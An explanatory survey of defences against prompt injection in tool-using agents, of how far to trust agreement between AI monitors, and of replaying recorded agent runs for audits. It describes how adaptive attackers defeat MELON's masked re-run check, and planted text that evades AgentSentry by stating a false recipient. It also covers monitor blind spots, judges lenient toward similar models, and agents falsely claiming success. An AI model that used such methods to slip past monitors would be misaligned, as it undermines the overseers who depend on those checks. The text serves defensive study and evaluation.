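The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, chat and office tools. It combines 97 user tasks with planted instructions to make 629 attack cases. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, MELON reduced the average attack success rate across four kinds of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80.41% to 68.04%.

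The table shows what happened on the hardest kind of attack when the researchers changed one part of MELON at a time.

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.03% | 80.41% |
| MELON | 0.95% | 68.04% |
| User's request deleted, not replaced | 2.70% | 69.07% |
| No cache | 1.75% | 67.01% |
| Whole responses compared, not just tool calls | 17.33% | 78.35% |

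Comparing whole responses hurt results by far the most, because the two runs' explanations differ even when their calls match. By comparison, the similarity threshold hardly mattered. Attack success stayed between 0.95% and 1.11% for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, probably because the masked run usually produced either nearly the same call or none.

### False alarms and missed attacks

MELON raised false alarms on nine of 97 ordinary tasks (9.28%), although the paper's breakdown by type of agent adds up to eight. *MELON* argues that all of these were real security risks, because the users had told the agent to carry out instructions from outside sources without checking them. One user, for example, asked the agent to do everything on a web page's to-do list.

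The argument is weaker for another published example, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The bill gives the total and the account to pay. A forged bill would look the same, so some caution makes sense, but this agent's whole job is paying bills, and an alarm that goes off for both genuine and forged bills doesn't help the owner tell them apart.

The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models:

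- In 48, the attack achieved its goal through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. There was no harmful tool call to compare.
- In ten, the original run used information it already had, while the masked run made new calls to fetch it.
- In four, the original run invented the information instead of calling a tool.
- In four, the agent called tools that didn't exist, and the two runs no longer matched.

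A better matcher wouldn't help with the 48, because MELON doesn't check replies. An overseer who worries about such attacks needs a separate check on what the agent tells the user.

### The claimed error bound

The paper's title calls the defence "provable". This refers to a version that uses *n* different neutral requests and raises the alarm if the average similarity exceeds a threshold θ. If μ is the expected similarity for attacks and is above θ, the paper bounds the chance of missing an attack by:

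exp(−2*n*(μ − θ)²)

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its expected value. The paper's example uses 100 requests, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, so the exponent is −2 × 100 × 0.2², or −8. This gives a bound of about 0.00034, although the paper prints 0.00018.

The assumption that the runs are independent is a bigger problem than the arithmetic slip. All 100 masked runs use the same model, read the same planted text and are compared with the same original action, so they can all fail together, as samples in a vote can. An attack that works through the agent's reply would go undetected in every run.

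The bound is also barely relevant to the version in the experiments, which used a single neutral request. With *n* = 1 and the same values, the bound is about 0.92. Four other requests, each tested alone, gave attack success rates between 0.95% and 1.43%, but those results don't show whether different requests miss the same attacks.

### Weakening the retrieved text instead

AttriGuard reverses MELON's test by keeping the user's request and weakening the retrieved text. A language model rewrites structured data in that text as plain sentences and turns commands into descriptions, so "Send the report" becomes "The text asks for a report to be sent." The agent then proposes its next step again, with the same history of actions. If the user's request supports the original call, the agent should propose it again. AttriGuard therefore flags a call that has no match, and a false match can let an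 attack through.

AttriGuard (He et al.) compares the calls in three stages. A call fails if the re-run never calls the same tool, and passes if the re-run calls that tool with the same arguments in canonical form. Otherwise, a language model judges whether the call is consistent with the user's task, given the calls from the re-run. On GPT-4.1-mini, removing the judge and requiring exact matches lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.59% to 64.71%. Attack success was zero either way, so the judge's tolerance did not measurably weaken security. But attack success rose to 12.17% when the rewriting step only flattened structured data and left commands as they were.

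They also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked, could see which calls it blocked, and had 200 tries at each of 61 cases. On Gemini 2.5, attack success against MELON rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 81.97% with these attackers, and to 90.16% when they had 500 tries. MELON detects an attack only when the original and masked runs respond to the planted text in the same way, so an attacker who can observe the results can search for text that makes the two runs respond differently.

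AttriGuard's rate was 6.56% with either number of tries. All the successful attacks asked for something that could pass as a helpful part of the user's task, in this case visiting a website. These results come from He and colleagues, who designed AttriGuard, so an independent test of adaptive attacks would be valuable. But even if their figure for MELON is somewhat too high, MELON's 0.24% result on fixed attacks is very weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

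### Combining both kinds of re-run

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies both the request and the retrieved text. Given a masking prompt, the model first judges whether the text tries to control the agent and quotes the relevant passages. A program removes those passages to make a cleaned copy. AgentSentry can then compare the agent's next action across the four combinations of the two requests and the two versions of the text.

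The main alarm has two conditions. The pending action must disappear when the cleaned copy replaces the original text and the user's request stays in place. The action that the agent proposes in the masked run must also disappear after cleaning. Other rules check for gradual changes over three steps and for planted actions that the agent carries out later.

The matcher treats two actions as the same only if their tool names and all their arguments are identical after it normalizes capitalization, spacing and list order. Even the body of an email must match exactly, so a change in wording can make a legitimate action seem to disappear. The condition on the masked run limits the resulting false alarms by requiring evidence that the text contains an instruction.

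Another defence, *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need to match actions because it tests only the call that the agent has proposed. It measures how much less likely that call becomes when it removes the user's request or one piece of retrieved text. If a piece of text makes the call more likely than the request does, the system cleans that text. Some commercial models don't reveal the probabilities needed for this test, so a smaller model calculates them.

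Zhang and colleagues tested all four systems on a newer version of AgentDojo. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, averaged over three kinds of attack.

| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | False alarms on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.17% | 50.40% | 0% |
| MELON | 0.95% | 30.25% | 23.71% |
| AttriGuard | 4.15% | 72.29% | 25.77% |
| CausalArmor | 12.23% | 55.92% | 57.73% |
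| AgentSentry | 0% | 74.13% | 2.06% |

MELON's false alarm rate is more than twice the rate reported in its own paper, and AttriGuard no longer stops every attack. AttriGuard and AgentSentry each had an attack success rate of zero when their own designers tested them on fixed attacks, so someone without a system in the comparison needs to confirm the ranking.

Much of AgentSentry's advantage in usefulness comes from continuing with the cleaned text after an alarm, whereas MELON ends the run. In a test on office tasks with another model, AgentSentry completed 92.32% of the users' tasks under attack when it continued after alarms and 55.36% when it stopped at each one. No attacks succeeded in either case. Part of MELON's low usefulness under attack therefore comes from ending the run after a match, rather than from the matching itself.

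AgentSentry did worse on harder tests. In long tasks where the planted text acted after a delay, spread through memory or was divided among several sources, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Another test used attacks aimed at AgentSentry's own mechanisms. Of the 19 that worked without a defence, two also worked against AgentSentry. In both, the planted text stated a false recipient as fact and contained no instruction for the cleaning step to find.

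### When the text is supposed to determine the action

These defences all treat strong dependence on retrieved text as a warning sign. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, point out that a user can authorize an action without supplying every detail. Someone who asks an agent to send money to Alice may expect it to look up her account number. The number has to influence the payment, but the user still chose who gets paid.

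One test used 24 cases in which the authorized action stayed identical and only the source of one value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool. A method modelled on CausalArmor scored the actions. With both scoring models, the harmless change made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, it moved the score about twice as far as replacing the action with an unauthorized one.

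The same cases exposed a weakness in AttriGuard's matcher. In 240 trials of each kind, it blocked 47.1% of authorized calls and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorized ones. But 138 of the 240 unauthorized calls never reached the judge because they exactly matched the re-run, compared with 70 of the authorized calls. An exact match doesn't show that a call was authorized, because the agent can make the same unauthorized choice in both runs.

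AttriGuard did better than it had on single calls when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish 14 tasks with conflicting text in the retrieved material. The unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defence and 2 of 70 with it. Blocking a call often led the agent back to what the user wanted, so results for single calls can make the defence look worse than it is.

For the bill-paying agent, a re-run is most useful for catching actions the owner never asked for, such as emailing the company's files to a stranger. It is much less useful for checking the account number on an invoice, because that number is supposed to come from outside. The payment tool should take the account from an address book that incoming messages can't change, and ask the owner when an invoice lists a different one.

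## Agreement between monitors

An overseer who doesn't want to rely on one monitor can have two review the same run. If both object, the case for stopping the agent seems stronger, but if only one does, somebody has to decide whether to act. Before counting the monitors as agreeing or disagreeing, the overseer needs a rule for deciding whether they flagged the same action.

### Verdict, action or reason

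Suppose the bill-paying agent reads an invoice, looks up the supplier, checks the balance and pays "northwind-2". Two monitors give the same verdict, that the run is unsafe, but one may have flagged the payment and the other the lookup. Even if both flagged the payment, one may have flagged it because of the payee and the other because of the amount. The overseer needs only the verdict to halt the agent. Reversing the damage requires knowing which action caused it, and fixing the agent requires knowing both the action and why it was unsafe.

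Monitors often disagree about which action was the mistake. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), Shen, Tang and colleagues asked language models to mark the first mistake in 57 runs of a coding agent, 47 of which had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 marked the same step in only 21 runs.

Two monitors can reach the same verdict for different reasons. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, examined cases where a model and a clinician both judged a medical chatbot's answer incomplete. The two named the same omission in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping omissions in 45.2%, and entirely different ones in 30.2%. A program that used the model's reason to repair the answer would often address the wrong omission. GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons, so these percentages also depend on how it matched them.

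### Matching the flagged actions

Monitors may divide a run differently. For example, one may flag only the payment to "northwind-2", while the other flags the whole four-action plan. An overseer can compare the two by treating each flag as a flag on every action it covers. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) uses this method for readers who cut a text into segments of different sizes, giving each line its segment's label. In the payment run, this gives one action that both monitors flagged and three that only one did. If the overseer instead counts any two overlapping flags as a match, there is one shared flag and no disagreement.

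The overlap rule suits a halt that requires both monitors to agree, because the dangerous error there is a false non-match. But under this rule, a monitor that flags an entire run matches every flag the other monitor raises. Letting each flag match at most one other limits the problem. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes a more complete solution called gamma. It finds the best alignment between the units two people marked, accounts for differences in position and label, and corrects for chance.

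Loosening the rule for matching flagged steps helps only if the monitors chose steps close together. When Shen and colleagues allowed a gap of up to three steps between flags, agreement between GPT-5.5 and o3 rose only from 21 runs to 24. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), people looked for the root causes of failures in long agent runs. When two people chose different steps, their choices were within five steps of each other in only 31 of 185 cases. A rule loose enough to count the remaining pairs as the same would also match unrelated flags.

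Matching is easier with a list of known problems. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three language models judged whether a review had detected an error planted in a scientific paper, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. A live run has no such list, so the matcher has to compare two flags that may both be wrong.

### Cohen's kappa

Most actions in an ordinary run are harmless, so two monitors that seldom flag anything will agree on nearly all of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *P*ₒ be the share of actions on which the monitors agree, and *P*ₑ the share on which they would agree if each flagged actions at its usual rate but independently of the other. Then:

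κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

Suppose two monitors each flag 20 of 1,000 actions, and 5 of those actions are flagged by both. If they flagged actions independently, they would agree on 96.08% of actions by chance (0.02 × 0.02 for both flagging an action, plus 0.98 × 0.98 for both passing it). Now suppose the overseer adopts a looser rule that matches a flag on a payment with a flag on the lookup that supplied its payee, and the overlap rises to 15, with the total held at 1,000.

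| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | 5 | 15 |
| Only the first flags | 15 | 5 |
| Only the second flags | 15 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 965 | 975 |
| Raw agreement | 97% | 99% |
| Chance agreement | 96.08% | 96.08% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.74 |

The monitors have not changed, and neither have their flags. A kappa for flagged actions therefore means little without the matching rule.

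The 0.74 may also be too high, because the calculation leaves chance agreement at 96.08% even though a looser rule allows more accidental matches. Under the strict rule, two monitors that flagged at random would share 0.4 actions on average. If the rule accepted any two flags up to five actions apart, about 4 of each monitor's 20 flags would match by chance. The overseer can estimate the number of chance matches by shifting one monitor's flags along the run by a random distance, counting the matches, and repeating this many times. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* uses random shifts of this kind as a baseline.

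Kappa also depends on how many unflagged actions there are, which is hard to say if a monitor reports only problems. Radiologists have the same difficulty, since they list the lesions they find and not the places without one. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, let the number of unflagged items grow without limit. If *d* is the number of findings that both raters report, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one reports, kappa approaches:

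2*d* / (*b* + *c* + 2*d*)

Agreement here is the share of all flags that the other rater confirmed. It is 0.25 under the strict rule and 0.75 under the looser one. These estimates are rough because there are so few flags. The 95% confidence interval for the strict rule runs from about 0.11 to 0.46, and it assumes that observations are independent, which is seldom true of actions in the same run.

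Comparing monitors on larger units can hide disagreement between them. Carpentier and colleagues compared two radiologists' readings of whole-body scans from 84 children. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 when they matched individual lesions, but 0.92 when they compared only whether each child had any lesion. Similarly, two monitors can give the same verdict on a whole run even though they flagged different actions.

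Kappa is unstable when flags are very rare. If two monitors each flag one of the same 1,000 actions, kappa is 1 if they flag the same action. If they flag different ones, kappa is slightly below 0, even though raw agreement is 99.8%. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between a model judge and human annotators for two rare kinds of violation by coding agents, despite high raw agreement. When flags are rare, it is more informative to report how many actions were flagged by both monitors, only the first, only the second, and neither.

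### Shared errors

Monitors can also agree on a mistake. In the coding study, the closely related models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra marked the same step in 52 of 57 runs. Shen and colleagues estimated the agent's chance of success by restarting it many times from just before and just after the marked steps. For each model, 30 of the 46 steps it marked in failed runs hadn't lowered the estimate. Some may have been real mistakes from which the agent usually recovers, but they don't explain why the run failed. Both models also found mistakes in 8 of the 10 successful runs.

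Shared training data can directly cause monitors to agree. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) compared several checks on 456 customer service runs. A monitor trained to predict failure flagged 161 of the runs that the benchmark scored as failures, compared with 93 expected if the two were independent. Huang attributes the extra overlap to shared labels and treats the monitor and the benchmark as a single source of evidence.

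Cohen's kappa can't separate shared errors from shared success, because two accurate monitors agree mostly by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore calculate chance agreement from accuracy. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same form as kappa. For yes-or-no verdicts from models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, chance agreement is:

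*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

If two monitors are each wrong about 10 of 1,000 actions and their errors are independent, they agree 98.02% of the time. This is the agreement expected by chance, so CAPA is 0. Cohen's kappa would still be about 0.66 if 20 of the actions were harmful and each monitor had the same error rate on harmful and harmless actions. If the monitors instead share six of their ten errors each, raw agreement rises only to 99.2%, but CAPA rises to about 0.60.

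For multiple-choice questions, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). A monitor may therefore be lenient toward an agent built on a similar model, even if the two models come from different developers.

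In a comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across developers. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and older models, and it doesn't show that similarity causes models to judge similar models more leniently.

Newer studies express shared errors as a number of effective votes. If *n* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much independent information as this many judges:

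*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The table gives results from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026).

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
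| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's judges labeled pairs of sentences for entailment, using the same labels as some action matchers. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority choice of 100 people as the correct label and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings.

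Choosing models from different companies may do little to make their errors less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from one provider (0.40) as among those from several (0.42). The correlation between the errors of leading models and small models was only 0.07.

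A higher number of effective votes didn't always lead to better decisions. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On another, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the three leading models 68.0%. Jha (2026) explains in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* that skilled monitors agree partly because they find the same real problems, while much of the disagreement among weak monitors is noise. An overseer should therefore measure each monitor's accuracy before adding it for variety.

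### Acting on disagreement

In the kappa example, the strict matching rule leaves 30 disagreements to resolve and the looser rule leaves 10. People may be able to review every disagreement for one agent but not for thousands.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends taking the strictest verdict when a missed problem does much more harm than a false alarm. Its example is a payment desk that can release, hold or block a transfer. Fixed rules cover the limits and blocked accounts, while a language model can detect a message that pressures the clerk. Taking the strictest verdict prevents either source from relaxing the other's decision, whereas in a vote a lenient verdict could outweigh a warning. A source that fails to answer is counted as cautious.

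Adding a second monitor to check what the first one allows can raise more false alarms. *AgentTrust* (2026) had a language model review every tool call that its rules hadn't blocked. The share of harmful calls that got through fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. If those rates held for 10,000 calls of which 20 were harmful, the model would catch about one more harmful call and raise about 670 more false alarms. At two dollars per review, checking those false alarms would cost 1,340 dollars, which is worth spending to stop a harmful payment of 100,000 dollars but not one of 1,200. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) likewise weighs the cost of an undetected error against the cost of human review to decide which content moderation decisions to send to people.

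Requiring more monitors to agree reduces false alarms but can discard most detections. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested three rules for spotting false citations by looking them up in three databases.

| Flag a citation if | False citations caught | Genuine citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half confirm it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

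Some false alarms came from failed lookups that the checker treated as missing records. A gate that treats a monitor's failure to respond as a reason for caution also raises false alarms during an outage, so it should hold the payment and retry before calling a person.

A majority vote works badly when most of the monitors miss the same attacks. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), requiring rules and a language model to agree discarded most of the model's detections, because the rules missed every attack of medium or high difficulty. A cascade did better, letting only the two most precise rules raise an alarm alone and leaving all other messages to the model. With Gemma 4 as the model, the cascade removed 27 of the 84 false alarms that occurred when any rule could raise an alarm.

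Studies of breast cancer screening have much larger samples. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. Patients were recalled if either of two radiologists requested it. The second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, which is between six and seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

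*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* describes another programme, in which radiologists discussed the cases on which they disagreed. Those cases included 697 (23%) of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, and a rule requiring both readers to flag a case would have missed them. Agreement also didn't rule out cancer. Of the 911 cancers that appeared between screenings, 735 were in women whom both readers had cleared, although some of those tumours may not have been visible at the time.

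A different kind of monitor can catch problems that a second language model would miss. In Huang's comparison, the benchmark's scoring flagged 231 of the 456 runs, and adding a program that checked the company's rules raised the total to 391. Many of the added runs had reached the right outcome but broken a rule. Stopping the agent for every flag would have interrupted 86% of the runs, so an overseer would have to rank the rules by severity.

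The gain from combining monitors can also be small. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested methods for detecting runs in which an agent wrongly claimed success. When each method flagged 10% of runs, a lightweight text classifier found 72% of these cases and the best language model judge found 13%. Combining their scores raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855.

Hossain and colleagues suggest choosing the combination rule on a small set of examples with trusted answers. When they did this with four rules on eight fact-checking datasets, plain majority voting won every time. For monitors of agents, the trusted set should include harmful actions that one monitor is known to miss, since ordinary runs may contain too few of them to show how the rules differ.

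## Replaying a recorded run for an audit

An auditor may start work months after the monitors disagreed about a payment, when only the record of the run remains. Replaying that record can help establish what the agent did and whether it would do the same again. But people use "replay" for several procedures, which support different conclusions.

### What runs during a replay

Suppose the bill-paying agent sent 1,200 dollars to "northwind-2", and the auditor wants to know why.

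| Procedure | What runs | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Nothing | Which steps the recorder captured, and in what order |
| Re-running the code with recorded responses | The program around the model, with answers taken from the record | Whether this program, given those answers, makes the same calls |
| Re-running the agent live | The model, the program and the tools | What the agent tends to do under present conditions |

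Replaying a run with live tools can do damage. If the tools still reach the bank, the replay pays the supplier again, as in variant (e) of the payment example. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the environment, including the address book from the day of the original run, or variant (g) could occur.

### Why live re-runs differ at temperature zero

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses among these tokens. At zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice it often doesn't.

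One cause is rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, so the order of additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in hosted models to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The auditor can't control how many other people are using the server. These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the model picks "eggs" in one execution and "butter" in another, and the rest of the text can diverge from there.

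*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs at temperature zero changed with the type and number of graphics processors, and that calculating in 32-bit precision removed nearly all the variation. Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size can produce identical outputs, though it runs more slowly. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly. An auditor who runs the model can use these methods, but users of a hosted model rarely can, and some leading models don't accept a temperature setting at all.

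One different token can lead an agent to make a different tool call and so get different information at the next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Across ten identical evaluations at temperature zero, one agent's solve rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Bellibatlu and colleagues likewise found that runs of their clinical agents typically differed from the start in three of four settings. Later differences may only be consequences of the first, which is another reason to compare actions taken in the same state.

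Long runs are especially unlikely to repeat. If each of *L* decisions recurs with probability at most κ, *Agentic Security* (2026) puts the chance that two whole runs agree at no more than κ^*L*. With κ = 0.99 and 100 decisions, that limit is about 37%. The paper recommends letting ordinary code make some of the decisions and considers lowering the temperature much less effective. By its own formula, though, halving either the number of decisions or the chance of a difference at each one raises the limit to about 61%. The advice is sound only because lowering the temperature usually changes that chance very little.

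Even a perfectly repeatable model would behave differently if its surroundings had changed. The supplier's record may be new, a tool may have a different default, or the provider may have replaced the model. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) calls this the Replay Divergence Problem, in which programs that read a fixed log can produce different outputs after the model version or prompt changes.

### Serving responses from the record

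Recording the model and tool responses avoids most of these difficulties. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, which writes every event of a run to an append-only log. It stores each model response under a digest of the whole request, and each tool response under the tool's name and a digest of the arguments. During replay, a request with the same digest gets the stored response. Requests need to be in a canonical form before the digest is computed, or a harmless change in key order would prevent a match.

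In strict mode, ActiveGraph compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first that differs. In permissive mode, it calls the model again for any request that no longer matches. A program that reads the clock can therefore pass a permissive replay and fail a strict one, so an auditor needs to know which mode a successful replay used. Nakajima claims that replaying a log is deterministic, but doesn't claim that running the agent is.

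Looking up recorded responses by tool and arguments alone would confuse a balance check before a payment with the identical check after it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a system for testing fixes. It numbers the calls to each tool instead, so the second call to a tool gets the second recorded response. The system stops if the number of calls to a tool changes, but it does not detect a change of order that keeps the number the same. If new code looks up two suppliers in the opposite order, it will receive each supplier's record in place of the other's. Matching on the tool, the arguments and the position would catch both problems.

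### Running one part with new code

Chronicle's main operation, cut-point replay, reuses some recorded responses and runs chosen parts live. In one of its six recorded incidents, a request for a trade of about $1,000 became an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay feeds the model's recorded order to a new version of the trading tool, so the auditor can see whether the tool's new limit blocks the sale.

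In all six incidents, the test failed on the unsafe code and passed on the repaired code and harmless edits. A test that took every response from the record failed on every version, because the tool's new code never ran.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Cut-point tests detected 51 of them, and tests that took everything from the record detected none. No recording could have exposed 110 of the changes, because the recorded input didn't reach the altered code or the tool made the same decision anyway. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through. A pass therefore shows that the repair stops that particular action, but a payment just below the limit needs its own test.

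The incidents are short and use only simulated models. In real use, if developers forget to mark a call, it runs live and Chronicle does not check it. A tool that reads hidden state, such as a clock or a database, may also behave differently on replay even when given its recorded input.

### NovaFabric's changing guarantees

NovaFabric, an open-source recorder, states a separate guarantee for each replay mode. Its default mode, "mocked", takes model responses from the record. In the September evaluation, *NovaFabric* (2026), none of ten replays called a live model, but only two finished within 300 seconds. The other eight were waiting for network connections because the tools still ran live.

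The replay reports made this worse because a field meant to count tool calls served from the record gave the number of calls in the original run, even though the replay had served none from the record. An auditor could have believed that the replay was isolated from outside systems.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes the October release, in which mocked replay also returns the recorded results of some tools. By default, the replay ends with an error if a call has no recorded response or a recorded response goes unused. The report leaves a new evaluation of tool replay to future work.

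Two other modes kept their names but changed their meaning. In September, "exact" meant re-running the agent with the same model and environment, and "semantic" meant calling a model again and comparing its answers by meaning. In the October release, neither runs the agent. "Exact" reports whether a run is eligible for exact reproduction, and "semantic" scores the recorded responses by text similarity. An audit report should therefore state the mode, the software version and what actually ran.

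### How often financial agents repeat themselves

The level of comparison can change the result as much as the kind of replay. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs by 12 combinations of model and task. In one task, the agent reviewed transaction alerts and chose to dismiss, investigate or escalate them. In the other, it fixed, escalated or set aside errors in financial data. Both tasks used invented cases and simulated tools.

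The study, called DFAH after its testing framework, compared final decisions, sets of tool names, and ordered sequences of tool names. The table gives the share of cases in which every trial agreed.

| Model and task | Trials per case | Decision | Tool set | Tool sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
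| GPT-OSS 20B, data errors | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |

Claude Sonnet 4 often reached the same decision about a data error by a different route. GPT-OSS showed the opposite pattern in compliance, and in three cases it used the same sequence of tools every time but its decision changed. Tool sequences and decisions need to be compared separately, because the same list of tool names can lead to different decisions.

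As with the clinical orders, these percentages also depend on the number of trials. If an agent independently gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that *k* trials agree is:

0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*

For three trials this is 0.729 + 0.001, or 73%. For eight it is about 43%, so the two scores of 84% for data errors are not equivalent. If each case had at most two possible labels, Claude Sonnet 4's 84% over three trials would correspond to an expected score over eight trials of about 63% if the variation was spread evenly across cases, and up to about 79% if it was concentrated in a few.

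In one case, about a negative trade price, Claude Sonnet 4's recorded decision was "quarantine" in all three runs, but the agent called the tool for escalating to a human in only one. Even the matching decisions are uncertain, because the software recorded "quarantine" by default when it couldn't find a decision in the agent's answer to a data case, and the logs don't distinguish these defaults from real answers. Each run contains five tool calls, and the software allowed five turns, so the agent may never have written a decision.

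These logs didn't consistently preserve arguments and results. A second study, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), recorded both and ran newer models three times on each case. Each score is the average share of runs that match the most common result, so the lowest possible score is 33%.

| Model | Decision | Tool names in order | Names, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
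| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

Some of the extra variation is free text, such as the reason given for escalating a case, but some of it changes what the agent learns. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. One run searched for past repairs with a different term and found nothing, while the other two found an entry summarizing 50 earlier cases. An auditor who recorded only tool names would have missed this difference.

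### One call, one response, two database changes

Recording arguments and results still leaves out some of the state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed all 71 failed runs in an archive from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. They executed the agent's original code without calling a model. They replayed each run twice under each of two conditions, for 284 attempts in all. The first condition reconstructed the declared settings, including the random number generator's starting value. The second also reset the generator before every recorded interaction.

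A replay passed only if it reproduced the printed output, the database changes, and the benchmark's verdict and test counts in both attempts. With the declared settings, 42 runs passed, compared with 68 when the generator was reset. Looser checks greatly reduced the gap.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset |
|---|---|---|
| Output, database changes, and verdict with test counts | 42 | 68 |
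| Database changes, and verdict with test counts | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict and test counts | 70 | 70 |

Under the declared settings, 25 of the 29 rejected replays stopped at text giving the expiry time of a login token, which is a temporary credential. When Liu and Lu let those replays continue, 24 reached the right database changes and verdict, and one didn't finish. The other four rejected replays matched in their output and verdict, but their databases contained different rows. Ignoring the expiry text was reasonable here because the code was fixed, but a live agent reads that text and might act differently because of it.

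Next, they took a run that had passed under both settings and added one call requesting a password reset code for the same email address. Both replays returned the same response but wrote different data to the database. The generators had reached different positions, and the difference disappeared when Liu and Lu aligned them before the call. Either reset code could have been valid, so this difference was probably harmless.

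A second test on the same run had a more serious result. The original run received the same login token every time it logged in, as did the replay that reset the generator. The replay with the declared settings received 20 different tokens, but still passed because the program printed only the first one. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to change a playlist using that first token. The service refused the change in the replay with one token, because logging out had cancelled that token, but accepted it in the replay with 20. A replay can therefore pass every check on a finished run and still respond to further actions differently from how the original run would have.

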